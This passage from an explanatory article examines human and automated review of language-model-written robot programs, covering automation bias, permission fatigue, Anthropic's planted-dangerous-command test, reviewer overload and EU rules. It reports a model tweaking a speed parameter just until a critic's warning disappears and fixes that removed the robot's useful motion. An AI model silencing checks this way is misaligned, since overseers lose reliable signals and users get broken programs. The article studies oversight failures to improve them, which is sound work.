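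The scores are also circular, because the same software that gave feedback to the participants with critics later marked their programs. An independent measure, such as robot experts rating the motions, would show whether the programs were safer in ways the critics don't measure. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't compared the critics with expert judgements, so the critics' detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

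The score doesn't include whether the robot completed the task. An arm that never moved would avoid most of the faults on the list.

Usability, satisfaction and reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Pressing "fix" without reading

When a user presses the fix button, the language model writes a new program, which the user doesn't have to read or simulate. One participant admitted to "just being kind of lazy" and assuming that the fixed code would work, then pressing the buttons again if it didn't. For this person, the critics had replaced inspection, even though the researchers designed the process to keep users involved.

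The language model responded to speed warnings just as narrowly. It kept changing the number in `reduce_speed` until the warning went away, without trying a different way to move. When the user and the model both respond only to the warning, a program can pass every critic but no longer do its job.

This happened to some extent with the overcautious fixes. One participant saw the robot get stuck trying not to hit an object, when the obvious solution was to move above it. The fix had removed the danger of a collision but also the useful part of the movement. A person therefore needs to recheck the whole task after each fix, not just confirm that the warning has gone.

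False alarms usually do less harm before a run than during one. Li and colleagues describe a study of software that interrupted robots when it predicted they would fail. The software had a false-alarm rate of 7.25 percent and did worse than never intervening, because it stopped too many runs that would have succeeded. A false alarm in the simulator only causes an unnecessary revision, unless that revision breaks a working program.

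In the test without participants, neither version resolved the warnings about pinch points where the arm could trap a hand. The researchers blame the small number of attempts, the limited function library and the arm's starting position. More revisions of the program won't help if the library has no function for choosing a safer arm posture. Someone has to extend the library, start the arm in a different position, or keep people's hands away from it.

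Participants also decided for themselves which warnings mattered. One wanted to finish the task first and leave the critics for fine-tuning later. Another wasn't bothered by joint speed because they assumed the robot would stand behind a barrier, which could be a good reason, but only if the barrier exists.

### What is left for the person?

Checkers can take over measurements that people do badly, such as comparing thousands of speeds with a limit. Somebody still has to write the rules and give the checker the information it needs:

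| Fault | A rule that would catch it | What the checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The apple loop never ends | Every loop has a time limit | The program text |
| The drone program treats degrees as radians | Every angle passed to `cos` is in radians | The unit of every value in the library |
| The stove stays on | The stove is off when the program ends | What each function does to the stove |
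| The arm moves too fast near someone | Stay below a set speed when a person is close | The execution trace and where people are |
| The robot moves the wrong cup | Move only the cup the user meant | What the user meant |

An engineer can write the first four rules once, because they can stay the same from one request to the next. Li and colleagues consider small, stable requirements like speed limits and workspace boundaries the easiest to enforce. In one set of 110 simulated drone flights designed to leave a permitted zone, the language model refused 48 of the commands and the control software blocked the other 62, which kept the drones inside without anyone having to read a program.

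The last rule changes with every request. A second language model could compare the simulated result with what the user asked for, but such judges are still unreliable. Li and colleagues report a test of 13 models that judged from images whether a robot had succeeded. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. In studies that report the direction of the errors, the models tend to accept failures. One model approved 61 of 101 failed runs.

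People don't always agree either. Three users who judged the same kind of generated simulated tasks approved 80, 63 and 41 percent of 30 tasks. For a household request, though, the person who made it has the final say on whether the robot picked the right cup. They can judge this from a simulated run without reading any code, if the virtual kitchen matches the real one.

The person also has to judge whether the rules fit the place. A limit of 1 m/s may be reasonable behind a fence, but it is four times the speed ISO 10218 allows for a slow manual run. A safe distance for an empty gripper may be too short when the robot is holding a knife. The operator, who knows the workspace, may be better at judging such limits than the programmer. For the operator to use that knowledge, the checker would have to display its assumptions along with its result: which objects it included, what speed it allowed,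 and whether it assumed anyone was in the room.

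## What happens when the reviewer is busy?

An operator may know how fast an arm can safely move in their workspace, but that doesn't help if they approve a program without looking at it. In most of the experiments on finding faults, participants had a handful of programs to check and nothing else to do. Someone who approves robot programs at work may see hundreds, nearly all without faults, while also doing another job.

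### Why do people stop checking?

One reason is automation bias, the trust in a machine's output that Zi and colleagues suspected in their students. Another is loss of vigilance, which sets in when people look for a fault that hardly ever appears. A third is habituation, in which a repeated request becomes so familiar that people answer it without reading it. All three can affect the same person at once, which makes them hard to separate in an experiment.

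For robots, the evidence of automation bias consists mainly of users' remarks. For example, two ADMIRABLE users thought the system knew more than they did, and a *RoboCritics* participant assumed that automatic fixes would work. Code review provides a better test. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an incomplete ChatGPT review reported no more of the planted problems than the others did.

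A more accurate machine can make this worse. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises research by Mosier and Skitka, who argue that people come to trust accurate systems, and that the more they trust automation, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. The same article cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who trace two kinds of error to limited attention: people may follow a machine's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, a reviewer might approve a harmful automatic fix, or miss a collision that the critics don't check for.

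Habituation is easiest to see among people who use coding agents, because many agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were busy. The paper therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

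Some people turn the requests off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted without prompting the user, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it approves everything inside the script. Approving a robot program that calls `parse_obj` likewise approves code that the model hasn't written yet.

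### How often do people approve a dangerous command?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93 percent of its permission requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97 percent. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

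A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, an attentive user should approve about 97 percent of them. People may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, not because they found a fault.

Anthropic tested how often people reject a dangerous command by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permissions. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the command. Auto mode, in which a language model, rather than the user, checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

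The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone would have let 116 dangerous commands through. Requiring a tester to approve each command as well would have stopped only six of them.

Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits both habituation and loss of vigilance, since each tester saw many harmless requests and a single dangerous one. Part of the drop could also have occurred because careless testers were overrepresented among those who saw the command late, since someone who clicks through requests quickly may reach the fiftieth sooner.

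Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. The company gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode in this experiment, and a checker that blocked nearly everything would also have a high detection rate.

Unlike these commands, a generated robot program usually reaches the reviewer as a whole, like a plan, and people do seem to look at plans more closely. But the planted commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a wrong angle unit is much harder to see, even for an attentive reviewer. No published study seems to have measured how detection changes as someone approves one generated robot program after another.

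### What did reviewers do when their work doubled?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before somebody merges it into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at this company between January 2024 and April 2026.

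By April 2026, active developers were producing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total number had grown 3.1 times, because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company's reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
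|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of unreviewed pull requests grew faster than their share of the total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review.

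The share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, falling from 91 to 85 percent. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow a change labelled as AI-written with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures can't show that reviews were as good as before. A lenient reviewer merges more changes, so the merge rate could stay stable even if standards fell. Reverts are a better measure of quality, but they happen only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out hidden defects, incidents or code that is harder to maintain.

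The researchers also didn't plant faults, so they don't know what share of faults reviewers caught in either period. The flat revert rate fits several explanations. Reviewers who approved changes without comment may have read them carefully and found nothing wrong, the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the earlier human reviews may never have caught much.

He and colleagues found that changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size, so reviewers didn't simply approve whatever AI had written. The labelled changes went through no more rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. Using AI to review code may not relieve reviewers much, either. *Level Up! AI-Driven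 Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up, although those already overloaded may have been more likely to adopt it.

A flat revert rate is also less reassuring for robot code than for other software. If the number of programs doubles and the share of faulty ones stays the same, there are twice as many faulty programs. A software company can often undo a bad change, but reverting a robot's program doesn't undo a burn from a pan the robot spilled.

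### What would 200 programs a day look like?

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how workload and detection combine. Suppose a language model writes 200 programs a day for the robots in a building, and 2 percent of them, or four, are unsafe. One reviewer finds 60 percent of the unsafe programs, a little below the share of faults that unhurried readers found in unfamiliar code. The reviewer also rejects 5 percent of the sound programs. On an average day:

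- unsafe programs caught: 4 × 0.60 = 2.4
- unsafe programs that run: 4 − 2.4 = 1.6
- sound programs rejected: 196 × 0.05 = 9.8
- share of rejections that are justified: 2.4 / (2.4 + 9.8) = 20%

So four out of five rejections are false alarms, even though the reviewer correctly approves 95 percent of the sound programs. Colleagues waiting for their robots may soon press the reviewer to approve more programs.

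The next table changes the number of programs and the detection rate, and keeps the other assumptions:

| Programs a day | Detection rate | Unsafe programs that run | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 0.4 | 20% |
| 200 | 80% | 0.8 | 25% |
| 200 | 60% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 200 | 30% | 2.8 | 11% |
| 200 | 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 3.5 | 5% |
| 400 | 60% | 3.2 | 20% |
| 400 | 30% | 5.6 | 11% |

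If the number of programs doubles and the reviewer stays equally careful, twice as many unsafe programs run. If the extra work also halves the detection rate, the number of unsafe programs that run rises by a factor of 3.5, from 1.6 to 5.6.

The reviewer probably could not stay equally careful. With 200 programs in an eight-hour day without breaks, they have 2 minutes 24 seconds for each, and with 400 they have 72 seconds. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues took just over four minutes on average for one short, unfamiliar program.

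If a better model wrote the 200 programs and only 0.2 percent were unsafe, the reviewer would catch one about every four days, and about 98 percent of their rejections would be false alarms. The reviewer would find it hard to stay alert. But even if they caught nothing, only 0.4 unsafe programs would run each day, compared with 1.6 in the original example. A safer model can therefore prevent more harm than an attentive reviewer, even if it makes the reviewer less attentive.

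### Can the reviewer have less to check?

Many requests to a robot are repeats, so one remedy is to save approved programs and review only new ones. Suppose 150 of the 200 daily requests can use a saved program. The reviewer then has more than nine minutes for each of the 50 new programs. If the extra time raised the detection rate to 80 percent, 0.2 unsafe new programs would run each day. Some saved programs would also have faults that the reviewer missed, and at the same rates these would account for about 0.6 of the 150 repeat runs. The total of about 0.8 unsafe runs a day is half the original figure, but most of them would come from saved programs that are no longer reviewed.

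Approving a program in advance works only if the robot runs that saved program, because the language model may write different code if it receives the same request again. The approval should also expire when something the program depends on changes, such as a library function, the gripper or the layout of the room. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a similar finding about software agents, that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

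People also tend to make reusable approvals too broad. According to Anthropic, almost half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval each time. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is practically the same as allowing everything. The robot equivalent would be approving every program that calls `move_to`. A safer approval would cover one exact program and a tested range for each parameter.

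Reviewing only the changed lines of a program saves time, but a small change can alter what the unchanged lines do. If a new first line doubles the robot's speed, every later movement is faster. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses a related problem with software agents, where each action is acceptable by itself but the sequence isn't. It proposes an approval screen that links a request to the earlier actions and their combined consequences. For robot code, the reviewer could see the changed lines next to a new dry run of the whole program.

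Software can also reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Claude Code makes 84 percent fewer requests when it may act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. The paper points out that this is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. A robot's sandbox might be an area that people can't enter, with limits on speed and force that the generated program can't change. The reviewer would then need to check only programs that leave this area or exceed the limits.

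### Can the reviewer stay alert?

The company could make unsafe programs less rare by planting some. If it adds eight known unsafe programs to the 200, the reviewer sees 12 unsafe ones among 208, or almost 6 percent instead of 2. The software must block the planted programs even if the reviewer approves them.

The company would also learn its reviewer's detection rate, which it couldn't otherwise know because faults that everyone misses go unrecorded. After 20 working days, it would have results from 160 planted programs, which would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points if the detection rate were 60 percent. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted programs, so the faults in them would have to resemble real ones, including missing lines. Anthropic's experiment used one planted command per session to measure attention, but didn't test whether regular planting improves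 it. This remedy seems to be untested for generated robot programs.

The remaining option is to give people enough time. At four minutes each, 200 programs take more than 13 hours, so the company needs two reviewers or fewer programs. He et al. recommend planning for review as carefully as for writing code, with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Otherwise, tired reviewers will probably choose for themselves which changes to skip.

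Setting aside time for review should at least reduce the skipping that practitioners described, but reviewers may not find more problems. Short sessions with few programs would also limit habituation, if the drop that Anthropic measured after 50 requests is at least partly real.

### What does Article 14 require, and does it cover robots?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mentions automation bias by name. Under the current wording, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that supply these systems) must enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the systems' output. Those people must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely.

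Awareness may not be enough, since the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* themselves reported that they had become less careful. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on how many outputs one person may review. It does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator might argue that 72 seconds per program is too little for that. A rule that two people must verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on providers, because automation bias also depends on the system's design and the conditions in which people use it.

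Article 14 won't apply directly to most robots. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act covering products that mainly follow their own sector's rules. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's own requirements, including Article 14, and apply by 2 August 2028.

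Until then, the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent rules specifically for AI, a gap that Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises. Ordinary machinery safety law still applies. Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses, such as employment and credit assessment. That list wouldn't normally include a program that moves a robot arm.

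Even in 2028, the new rules may not cover every system that writes robot programs. They will apply to AI that the Act classifies as high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine or is itself a product under the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council narrowed "safety component" to mean systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only automation or convenience don't count, even if part of a machine. A language model that writes programs for putting away cups would probably not be a safety component, but an automatic checker that blocks dangerous programs might be.
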